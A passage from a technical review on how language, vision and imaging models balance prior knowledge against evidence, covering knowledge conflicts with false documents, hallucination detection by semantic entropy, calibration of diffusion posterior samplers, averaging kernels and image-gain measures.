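The interference is S in the control prompt ("class") minus S in the "doctor" prompt. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, S was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor". The familiar meaning therefore reduced the odds of "forest" over "hospital" by a factor of about 6,300. But "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so a test that checked only which word was more probable would have missed the interference.

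Average interference was positive in all 11 open models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, which corresponds to dividing the odds by roughly 4 to 15. Interference was generally larger when the model had a stronger ordinary preference for the familiar word, as one would expect if the prior caused it. But the strength of that preference did not predict interference for redefinitions that reversed a word's meaning, such as "small" meaning "big", which also produced the least interference. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones tended to show less interference.

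Wang then looked for the source of the lost preference in five of the smaller models, using only the reversed meanings. Copying activations from the control prompt at three places (the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question) restored 92–106% of the difference. Using the new meaning's activation from an unrelated example worked less well, because it made the familiar word less likely but weakened the new meaning even more. The model must therefore retain the new association as well as suppress the old one.

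### Dropping correct knowledge

In May 2024, Google's search engine showed users advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. The advice came from a forum joke and a satirical article. In such cases, a model does harm by following the text.

More recent models make similar errors. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on professional questions in health, economics and psychology. They kept 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, then supplied documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

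Only about a third of the responses, including those to two older sets of questions, mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. But a question placed after a document can reasonably mean "according to this document", so giving the document's answer does not always show that the model abandoned its own.

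So Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks, such as drafting a health leaflet from the false document. The models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the document was highly implausible, but only about 25% of the time when it was highly plausible, which is also when users are least likely to notice the error themselves. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 more often refused.

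Weak evidence can be persuasive because of its wording. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed false claims in 19 ways and compared the responses of 16 open models. Appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. The tone people use with small children was also unusually persuasive. It makes sense to give a reference work more weight than someone's brother, but neither a command nor a change of tone adds evidence. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually accepted fewer false claims, although the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B accepted more than its base version.

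The size of an error matters as well. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but the model answered 20 from memory. It changed its answer to match a document that gave 30 mg and an altered one that gave 45, but still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Across their tests, models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a high probability to their own.

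### Why trusting the document is not a general cure

Longpre and colleagues made their model rely less on memorised answers by training it on passages with swapped names. Among questions from its training set where the model gave either the memorised or the substituted answer, the share of memorised answers fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model also became more accurate on unaltered passages from unfamiliar sources. But the training always treated the passage as correct, so a model that learns to follow the text perfectly will also repeat its false claims.

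A model can resist false texts without becoming more likely to reject correct ones. In ClashEval, Claude Opus adopted wrong answers from the text 31.3% of the time, about half as often as GPT-4o. When the text was right and the model's memory was wrong, both models adopted the text's answer about 90% of the time.

When the input does not reveal which source is right, the best choice depends on how often supplied texts are wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, build their argument on this point. Suppose a model recalls a dose of 20 mg and a supplied page gives 30. Nothing in the page's content or the model's confidence favours either. Let π be the share of pages that are sound and m the share of such questions that the model answers correctly from memory. If errors in the two sources are independent and exactly one source is right, the odds that it is the page are

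π(1 − m) / ((1 − π)m).

If the model is right half the time, m cancels out and the odds depend only on how many pages are accurate. When 25% are accurate, the odds favor the model's 20 mg by 3 to 1. When 95% are, they favor the page's 30 mg by 19 to 1. The best answer changes even though the question, the page and the model are the same. If the model were right 90% of the time, the odds for the page in the 95% case would fall to about 2 to 1.

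Suppose each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1, again with a model that is right half the time. In these conflicts, always following the page scores 2π − 1 on average, or −0.5 in the first setting and +0.9 in the second. Always answering from memory scores +0.5 and −0.9. A system with access to π can use the better rule in each setting and score +0.5 and +0.9.

Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this result. The average score of any rule that ignores π changes linearly with π. The best possible score is a convex function of π that never falls below any of these lines. They assume that only the share of sound texts changes between settings, not what sound and unsound texts look like. A fixed rule could still be best at every π if the input always revealed which source was right.

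Measuring how strongly a document and the model's memory disagree does not show which one to trust. AdaCAD, a contrastive decoding method, amplifies a document's effect on the model's predictions, and does so more strongly when that effect is larger. When Pham Van and Tran supplied false documents, AdaCAD's average amplification weight was 0.375 if the model knew the right answer and 0.367 if it did not, so the weight was almost no help in choosing between the two sources. On false documents about facts that Llama-3.1-8B knew, AdaCAD gave wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for ordinary prompting. On correct documents, it was the best method Pham Van and Tran tested with that model.

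### A reader with two voices

Pham Van and Tran built a system that keeps both answers until it has weighed them:

1. The language model writes short notes about what it knows on the facts in the document. It does this six times, because facts it knows well tend to recur, while guesses vary.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a matching expression of confidence.
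3. The two-voiced reader, which is the same language model with a different prompt, receives the question, the unedited document and the notes. It reports separately what the document says and what the model knows, and whether they agree. In the dose example, it would give both 30 mg and 20 mg, with their sources.
4. If the task requires one answer, a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate is right. It commits to the best one if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains.

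The operator states π, the expected share of correct documents. The classifier then adjusts the probability P of each answer that comes from the document:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀,

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P) and π₀ is the share of correct documents in the classifier's training data, 25%. If the classifier gives the document's answer a probability of 50% at that share, stating a π of 95% multiplies its odds by 57 and raises the probability to about 98%.

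Pham Van and Tran tested the system on GRACE, their own set of questions paired with correct, incomplete, false or contradictory facts from a knowledge graph. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3 and the best rival method scored 29.4. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5.

When Qwen knew the answer but received a false document, it answered correctly 67.0% of the time if it wrote the notes first. With an ordinary prompt, it answered correctly only 8.2% of the time, even though that prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge.

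The researchers also mixed correct and false documents in different proportions and gave the system the true share of correct ones. When half were correct, the system beat the best alternative by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama, even though the researchers chose that alternative after seeing the scores. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the document is already the best policy. Outside an experiment, an operator would have to estimate the share, for instance by checking a sample of documents.

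They had also developed the system on GRACE, so they wrote down their predictions and then tested it once on ClashEval, where about 89% of the documents contained altered answers. With Qwen, the system beat 10 of 11 rivals and tied with the other. With Llama, it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of questions scored −9.5. The classifier was badly overconfident on this unfamiliar material, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

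The system also needs a model with useful knowledge of its own. On a set of housing law questions, the model was wrong 60% of the time without documents. With Qwen, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary prompting. Raising the stated π to 99% increased the system's score only to 8.8.

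## Does disagreement between repeated answers reveal a guess?

The most common way to detect unsupported content is to run the same input through a model repeatedly and treat disagreement between the outputs as a warning. Pham Van and Tran's system does this with its repeated notes.

For images, a program draws many posterior samples from one measurement and computes how much each pixel varies between them. Suppose the camera records only the average of two pixels, and the only realistic pairs are (2, 8) and (8, 2), which are equally common. About half of the samples will show each pair, so each pixel will have a standard deviation of about 3, and a map of these deviations will mark both pixels as doubtful. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, a developer can instead train an ensemble, which is several networks with different random starting points, and compare their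 outputs.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Text is harder to compare, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the answers before measuring how much they vary:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Most of their tests used ten.
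2. Have a language model check whether each answer implies the other, and put two answers in the same group if both do.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, which is low when most answers fall into one group.

The formula, which *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also gives for models that take images, is

SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If the model's own probabilities are available, a program can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers, as the detector in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) does.

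When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings. The step that groups answers by meaning can go wrong. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely guess.

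The models in those tests are now old, and semantic entropy has strong competitors. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's outputs. None was best in every setting, but methods that combine several signals did well in most. On the benchmark used for *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone ranked wrong answers above right ones only 60% of the time, compared with 82% for a detector that combines it with 30 other features. Other work reduces the computation the method needs or makes it easier to inspect. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) clusters numerical representations of the answers instead of checking whether they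 imply each other, and performs almost as well.

### When every sample is the same guess

Suppose a model's prior gives one answer a probability of 99%, and the input contains no evidence either way. About 99 of 100 samples will give that answer. The entropy is 0.056, and ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time. If the prior had been even and clear evidence had raised the answer to 99%, the samples would look the same. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's output distribution, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, so it is the same whether the prior or the evidence produced that distribution.

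Spread across repeated answers measures the uncertainty that remains after a model has combined its prior with the evidence. It reveals gap filling when the prior allows many answers, as with Gemini 3 Pro's varied diagnoses of images it had not received, but misses it when the prior strongly favours one. If the pixel pair (8, 2) is 99 times as common as (2, 8) instead of equally common, the standard deviation of each pixel drops from 3 to 0.6, but a wrong guess is still off by 6 in both pixels. Spread can miss evidence override for the same reason. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs in all ten answers has a semantic entropy of zero.

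A narrow spread among repeated answers correctly indicates a low risk of error if the prior fits the population, but it is misleading when the prior doesn't fit the particular case.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data and makes consistently. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar added that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

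In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detection methods catch such errors in four open models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. The table shows how often each method ranked an error as more doubtful than a correct answer. Each range covers the four models and two sets of questions.

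| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it was almost bound to miss the self-consistent errors, which Tan and colleagues selected for having none. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative because they don't compare samples.

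How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. The errors that remain in a better model may therefore be harder to detect by resampling. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current models.

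A second model helps because it has a different prior. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But models can also share a prior. Most errors in the CounterCount tests were the usual count, so several of those models would often agree on the wrong number. Models in an image ensemble are even more alike if they were all trained on the same images.

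### Samplers with the wrong spread

So far we have assumed that the samples are faithful draws from the posterior. In practice, diffusion programs only approximate posterior sampling, so the spread of their samples can be wrong even if their prior is right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial problem with 16 unknown values. The instrument measured 14 of them. The other two formed two clusters, and the researchers could compute the true posterior. Some programs never produced samples from the less probable cluster, and others packed their samples too tightly within a cluster. Accuracy did not reveal these faults. Samples from one program, RED-Diff, matched the posterior badly, but their root-mean-square error was 1.11, slightly better than the 1.13 of true posterior samples.

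For real images nobody knows the true posterior, so Qiu and colleagues propose a test that needs only the slope of its logarithm, called the score. This is the sum of the prior and evidence terms that diffusion methods use at each denoising step. The test relies on an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein. For a single unknown with score s(x), and any suitable smooth function f,

E[s(x) f(x) + f′(x)] = 0

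if the values of x are draws from the posterior. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the score is −x. Choosing f(x) = x turns the left side into 1 − E[x²], which is zero when the samples have the right variance. If their variance is only 0.25, the result is 0.75, which exposes the narrow spread. The test, called score-KSD (for kernel Stein discrepancy), finds the largest violation over a broad family of functions. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within one task.

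DPS and RED-Diff reconstructed a CT scan from 20 X-ray views with almost equal accuracy, at 31.5 and 31.3 decibels. But DPS's samples were much less consistent with the posterior, with a score-KSD of 2,212 compared with 84 for RED-Diff.

A program could get the odds between two distant clusters of answers badly wrong and still do well on this test. A score describes only local slopes, and the slopes within each cluster are nearly the same whether the odds are even or 99 to 1. The prior term also comes from the diffusion model itself, so the test shows whether a program samples faithfully from the posterior its prior implies, but not whether that prior is right.

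Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, looked for the cause. At each denoising step, a sampler must calculate how well its half-finished image agrees with the measurement. Calculating this exactly would require averaging over every clean image the half-finished one could become, which takes too long. DPS uses a single clean image instead, and other methods use a bell curve around that image.

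Burns and Fridovich-Keil replaced the prior with a finite set of examples, which turns the average into a sum that a computer can evaluate. Each example's weight in the posterior is proportional to the probability that it would have produced the measurement. The result closely approximated the correct distribution at most steps, and they compared the samplers against it.

When the prior had several clusters, the bell curves were often too wide, so the measurement had too little influence in the middle of the process and some samples ended in a cluster that the measurement ruled out. This happened with a linear instrument, the exact prior, and evidence strong enough to leave only one cluster possible, so the sampler itself caused the evidence override. Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that the same error could lead an MRI program to produce a tumour-free image from measurements of a tumour. Their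 experiments used simple artificial distributions, so they establish the mechanism but not how often it occurs in hospital scans.

Other tests against known posteriors had mixed results. In *Can Diffusion Models Provide Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Inverse Problems?*, Scope Crafts and Villa (2025) found that a family of samplers designed to avoid the approximation at intermediate steps did well on model problems based on inpainting and X-ray tomography. They all failed on phase retrieval, where the instrument records a wave's intensity but not its phase.

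An inexact forward model also causes false confidence. A deblurring program usually treats its estimate of the blur as exact, so it distorts the picture to compensate for errors in that estimate. Shangguan and Goyal's *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models* (2026) included the uncertainty about the blur in the evidence term. In the paper's main test with Gaussian blur, this lowered the squared error by 9–20%, depending on the sampler. It also improved scores that rate the whole set of samples as a prediction of the true image.

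### Simulation-based calibration

A more direct check compares the spread with known truths. Simulation-based calibration works as follows:

1. Take a true signal at random from the population that the prior represents.
2. Simulate its measurement, including noise.
3. Give the measurement to the program and draw, for example, nine posterior samples.
4. Choose a quantity to compare, such as the brightness of one region, and count how many of the nine samples have a lower value than the truth.
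5. Repeat with many signals and plot how often each count from 0 to 9 occurs.

If the program is calibrated, the truth and the nine samples are ten independent draws from the same posterior, so the truth is equally likely to take any place in the order. The number of samples below the truth should then take each value from 0 to 9 in about 10% of the trials. If the samples are too narrow, the truth lies below or above all of them too often, and the plot of these counts rises at both ends. If they are too wide, the plot bulges in the middle. If the counts pile up at one end, the samples are systematically too high or too low.

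In the Gaussian example, where signal and noise both have a variance of 1, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. If a sampler used half that standard deviation, the mean of many samples would be just as accurate on average. But the truth would lie outside the middle 80% of its samples in about 52% of trials, instead of 20%.

Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, applied this check to the part of a signal that the instrument cannot measure. They first split the variance of that hidden part, given a reading y, into two terms:

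Var(hidden | y) = E[Var(hidden | measured)] + Var(E[hidden | measured]),

where "measured" stands for the true value of the part that the instrument does record, and the outer average and variance run over its possible values given y. With the two-pixel camera, the hidden part is the difference between the pixels. Suppose that for any given average, the difference has a variance of 4 and its mean equals the average. If noise leaves the average uncertain with a variance of 1, the difference has a total variance of 5. A less noisy camera could remove the 1. The 4 will remain for as long as the camera records only averages, so a good program should report it and not try to eliminate it.

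Guo and colleagues then simulated brain activity at 4,699 points and its effect on 60 scalp electrodes. They compared two programs that differed only in the network that fills in the hidden part. The two programs' reconstructions correlated almost equally well with the true activity (0.698 and 0.693), but neither program was calibrated. The first program's samples had too much hidden activity, while the second's had too little and hardly varied. A user who relied on disagreement between samples would have mistaken the second program's guesses for measurements. A map of the first program's uncertainty looked plausible, with the largest values deep in the brain, where scalp electrodes are least sensitive, and only the calibration plots showed that the amount of uncertainty was wrong.

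A flat plot is necessary for calibration but doesn't prove it, because each plot checks only one quantity. A program could ignore its input, return random draws from the prior and still pass, since the truth is also a random draw from the prior. Comparing a quantity that involves the measurement, such as how badly each image fits it, can expose such a program, because the truth would fit better than nearly all of the samples.

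Spread can also be a good guide to error. Zhao, Scognamiglio and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Diffusion Priors for 3D Mapping of the Dark Universe*, reconstructed dark matter from the slight distortions its gravity causes in images of distant galaxies. We can view each structure from only one direction, so its depth is very uncertain, and the program has to rely heavily on a prior learned from simulated universes. In tests on simulated data, the standard deviation of the samples at each location had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual error, and the two were nearly equal over most of the volume. For an ensemble of networks, the correlation was 0.90.

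A correlation between spread and error shows that the spread is larger where the errors are larger, but it would be the same if every standard deviation were halved. Zhao and colleagues expect ranges computed from their samples to be calibrated on real observations. That also requires the simulations to resemble the real universe.

### A prior from the wrong population

Simulation-based calibration draws its true signals from the same population as the prior, so it can't show how the program performs on a different one. In the Gaussian example, the training signals average 0, and for a reading y the program reports y/2 ± 0.71. If a user applies it to signals that average 4, its estimates are too low by 2 on average, and ranges that should contain the truth 95% of the time contain it only 19% of the time. The program still reports ± 0.71, and its calibration plot for the original population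 is still flat.

Strong evidence largely corrects this. If the noise variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the average error falls to 0.04 and the ranges contain the true value 93% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues tried a similar change with CT. They trained a prior on one collection of chest scans and used it on a scan from a second collection, which came from cancer patients. The table shows the average accuracy of 50 samples and how much their accuracy varied.

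| Program | Accuracy in decibels, familiar → unfamiliar collection | Standard deviation between samples | Score-KSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 31.52 → 24.79 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 2,212 → 2,109 |
| RED-Diff | 31.31 → 25.36 | 0.09 → 0.07 | 84 → 111 |
| DAPS | 28.23 → 25.03 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 11 → 17 |
| PnPDM | 27.40 → 24.36 | 0.48 → 0.14 | 404 → 383 |
| DiffPIR | 22.02 → 20.20 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 2,904 → 3,408 |

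Every program became 2 to 7 decibels less accurate on the unfamiliar collection, but the samples did not disagree noticeably more, and for three programs they disagreed less. Qiu and colleagues write that score-KSD consistently rose on this collection, but for DPS and PnPDM it fell slightly. The comparison uses one image from each collection, so the unfamiliar image may have been harder to reconstruct. The standard deviation here also measures how much the samples vary in accuracy, which can stay the same while their content varies.

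Zhao and colleagues tested their program on a simulated universe with massless neutrinos, which has more pronounced structure than the training universes. The program's map of matter as seen from Earth, which the data constrain well, had a correlation of 0.98 with the truth, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for two universes like those in training. They attribute this to the stronger signal partly overcoming the wrong prior. At full resolution in depth, where the data provide little information, the correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.23 and 0.27.

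A change of population sometimes shows in the measurements. In the Gaussian example, readings from the training population average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so a run of readings around 4 would be a clear warning. But a change confined to the null space does not affect the measurements. Suppose (8, 2) was 99 times as common as (2, 8) in the training data and the odds are reversed where the camera is now in use. Every reading is still 5, so the program returns (8, 2) in about 99 of 100 samples, but that answer is now wrong in 99 of 100 cases.

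Checking for this requires true signals from the new population, which may not exist. *Uncertainty Quantification for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors under Distribution Shift* notes that existing methods either need calibration data from the right population (as standard conformal guarantees do), give only heuristic estimates, or measure a different kind of uncertainty.

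## How can one test how much the evidence contributed to an answer?

A model can be confident because the input was clear or because its prior was strong, and running the same input again doesn't show which. To find out, one has to change the evidence or the prior and see how much the answer changes.

With bell curves, the contribution of the evidence is an exact number. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument reads 3. The posterior mean is then

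w × 3 + (1 − w) × 0, with w = 1 / (1 + noise variance).

| Noise variance | Weight on the reading, w | Estimate | Divergence of posterior from prior | Divergence if the reading were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 nats | 0.003 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 4.46 nats | 0.74 nats |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(posterior / prior) over the posterior. It is zero if the reading left the posterior equal to the prior, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Iagaru and colleagues mention comparing the posterior with the prior as one Bayesian approach to detecting hallucinations.

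The weight depends only on the noise, so it measures how closely the estimate would follow any reading. The divergence also depends on the reading. For example, precise readings of 0 and 3 both have a weight of 0.91, but the divergence is much smaller for the reading of 0 because it leaves the estimate where the prior had put it. A small divergence can therefore mean that the evidence was weak, or that it was strong and agreed with the prior.

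### Averaging kernels

Atmospheric scientists routinely publish this weight. A satellite measures radiation, and a program called a retrieval estimates from it how much of a gas is present at each height. Some heights barely affect the radiation, so the retrieval also needs a prior profile of the gas. Apart from the effect of noise,

estimate = prior profile + A × (true profile − prior profile),

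where the matrix A is the averaging kernel. ECMWF's *Comparing satellite data with models*, a tutorial from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, follows Rodgers (2000) in defining A as the linearised retrieval multiplied by the forward model. With a single unknown, A is just w.

Each row of A shows how the estimate at one height responds to the true amounts at all heights. Suppose the prior is 100 units of carbon monoxide at two heights, and the true amount is 150 at both. If the row for the upper height is (0.7, 0.2), the retrieval gives 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145 there. If the row for the lower height is (0.05, 0.05), it gives 105. The small numbers in that row show that the 105 comes mostly from the prior. Someone who saw only the estimates would think that the lower air was fairly clean.

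The kernel also prevents false disagreements. An atmospheric model that correctly predicts 150 at the lower height would seem to be wrong by 45. But if a scientist first puts the model's profile through the same formula, the model's value also becomes 105. *How to use and interpret MOPITT Retrievals*, a page from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR) about a satellite instrument that measures carbon monoxide, says that users must apply the kernels in such comparisons and need the prior data to calculate them. A UCAR technical note also shows how to combine the rows into a single kernel for the total amount of gas in a column of air.

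In their review *Estimating and reporting uncertainties in remotely sensed atmospheric composition and temperature*, the retrieval specialists von Clarmann, Degenstein and colleagues (2020) write that it is extremely important to know how the prior influenced the result, and that data providers don't always report this. One obstacle is that kernels and similar matrices can take up orders of magnitude more space than the estimates. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a full kernel would have about 39 billion entries. A developer can still check a single detail by adding it to a test image, simulating the measurement and seeing how much of it appears in the reconstruction.

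### Swapping the prior

Another test is to keep the measurement fixed and change the prior. In the bell-curve example, moving the prior's mean from 0 to 4 raises the estimate from 0.3 to 3.9 when the noise variance is 9, but only from 2.73 to 3.09 when it is 0.1. The change is 4 × (1 − w), so dividing it by 4 gives the weight on the prior, even when the true value is unknown.

Jia and colleagues also swapped priors, but to find out when a diffusion model trained on the wrong kind of picture is good enough. They used the same reconstruction method with models trained on faces, bedrooms and churches. Lower scores are better on LPIPS, the feature-based measure.

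| Pictures and task | Accuracy in decibels, matching prior | Accuracy, mismatched priors | LPIPS, matching prior | LPIPS, mismatched priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, scattered pixels missing | 33.78 | 32.62–32.76 | 0.15 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Bedrooms, scattered pixels missing | 28.88 | 27.78–28.66 | 0.20 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Churches, scattered pixels missing | 24.93 | 23.56–24.22 | 0.23 | 0.28–0.36 |
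| Faces, fourfold enlargement | 31.27 | 30.10–30.34 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Bedrooms, fourfold enlargement | 26.59 | 25.88–26.30 | 0.25 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Churches, fourfold enlargement | 23.09 | 22.68–22.86 | 0.27 | 0.33–0.41 |

Using the wrong prior worsened the results by at most 1.4 decibels. In one run, the early versions of a face had the straight edges and boxy shapes of a bedroom, which faded as the program fitted the measured pixels. But the choice of prior had more effect on how some of the pictures looked, as measured by LPIPS. A face prior raised the LPIPS of churches with missing pixels from 0.23 to 0.36.

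To measure how distinctive the evidence was, Jia and colleagues hid 70% of the pixels in a picture and compared the rest with every picture in a dataset. For every picture they tried, the second-best match had a mean squared error at least 0.09 higher than the best match, on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, so the visible pixels clearly identified the picture. When they hid a large square instead, the mismatched prior failed.

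These results suggest a test that needs no true image. A user reconstructs the same measurement with two different priors and compares the outputs. If a detail changes with the prior, the measurement did not determine it. If a detail stays the same, it may have come from the measurement or from something the priors share. Two models trained only on healthy brains could both leave out a tumour, and even the face and bedroom models had learned nearly the same local structure. The test also requires a method that keeps the prior separate from the forward model. Otherwise, as with a network trained to go straight from measurement to image, a developer would have to train a second network on different pictures.

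### The hallucination index

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, compare reconstructions with the true image instead of with the prior's predictions. They simulate many noisy measurements of one true image, reconstruct each of them and call the distribution of the results p. The reference distribution q is the true image with noise added, so that it looks as noisy as the reconstructions. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two,

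H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx),

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A test of the index used electron-microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 noisy versions of each test image. Less measurement noise lowered both the squared error and the index. More denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index, so a user who looked only at squared error would choose the settings that produce the most hallucination by this measure.

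The index does not measure how much the evidence contributed to an answer. In the bell-curve example with a noise variance of 9, suppose the true value is 3 and the program returns the posterior mean. Over many readings, its estimates average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reference has the same standard deviation but averages 3, so the index is almost exactly 1. If the true value is 0, the estimates and the reference are both centred on 0, and the index is 0. The program gives the reading a weight of 0.1 in both cases. A low index means that the outputs are close to the truth, which can happen because the prior was right.

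The index also has practical problems. It is always 100% for a program that aims at noise-free images, because the reference is then a single image. Tivnan and colleagues accept this because they regard any variation left in such outputs as hallucination, not noise. In *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) consider the index useful for comparing programs but point out that nobody knows what value would be unacceptable in a clinic. They add that the noise in PET scans (images of a radioactive tracer in the body) does not follow the bell curve that the reference assumes. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), the index summarises the overall discrepancy in one number, whereas sFRC marks the regions that may contain invented structure.

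### Removing the image

An averaging kernel is a slope, so it doesn't suit answers that change in jumps. In the three-valued example from the start, the MAP estimate is +1 for every positive reading. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, although the reading decides between +1 and −1. For words and other discrete answers, one can use image gain instead, as in the tests on Greek transcripts. For an answer a to a question q about an image v, it is

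gain(a) = log P(a | q, v) − log P(a | q, no image).

Ahmed and colleagues call the same quantity the evidence advantage. We can interpret it using the misspelled "prbolem" example, where the prior again favours "problem" by 999 to 1 and the model uses Bayes' rule correctly.

| Scan | Evidence for "prbolem" over "problem" | Probability of "problem" with the image | Gain of "problem" | Gain of "prbolem" |
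|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained | 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 100 to 1 | 90.9% | −0.09 | 4.5 |
| Clean | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 6.9 |

The difference between the two gains (0, 4.6 and 13.8) is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures how strongly the image shifted the model toward one answer over the other. The gain of the chosen answer alone can be misleading. If a clean scan shows the correct spelling, "problem" has a gain of at most 0.001, hardly different from its gain on the stained page, because its probability can rise only from 99.9% to 100%. But if the scan favours "problem" by a million to one, "prbolem" has a gain of −13.8, which shows that the image ruled out the misspelling. A low gain for the chosen answer is therefore a reason to check the gains of rival answers before concluding that the model ignored the image.

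Gain also measures only what the model extracted from the page. If the model fails to detect a sharply printed misspelling, both gains will be near zero, just as they are for a stain. A person would have to look at the page to tell evidence override from gap filling.

An answer with a high gain can still be wrong. When Karamolegkou and colleagues examined transcripts of Greek pages, the errors in which a model replaced Greek characters with Latin ones had a high gain in all three models tested. The image had prompted these errors, perhaps because several letters look alike in the two alphabets.

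The comparison also depends on what the model does without an image. Ordinary training doesn't cover that input, so the model's probabilities for it are partly arbitrary. Suppose a model trained to decline when the image is blank answers "no fracture" with a probability of 95% for every X-ray and 0.1% for a blank image. The gain is then 6.9 for every X-ray, although the answer never depends on what the X-ray shows. Comparing the model's answers across X-rays would reveal this.

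One can also measure how much the question contributed. Ben-Levi and colleagues define a Prior Harnessing Index,

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?"),

with no image in either case. Added to the image gain of the correct answer, it gives the total change from a prompt with no content to the full question and image. For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the index averaged 1.20 on the academic questions of MMMU-Pro, which corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct answer by 3.3. On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the wording alone made the correct answer less likely.

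### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding uses the same difference to change the output. In its simplest form, the program chooses the word with the highest value of

log P(a | q, v) + α × gain(a),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) makes the comparison with a distorted image instead of a missing one.

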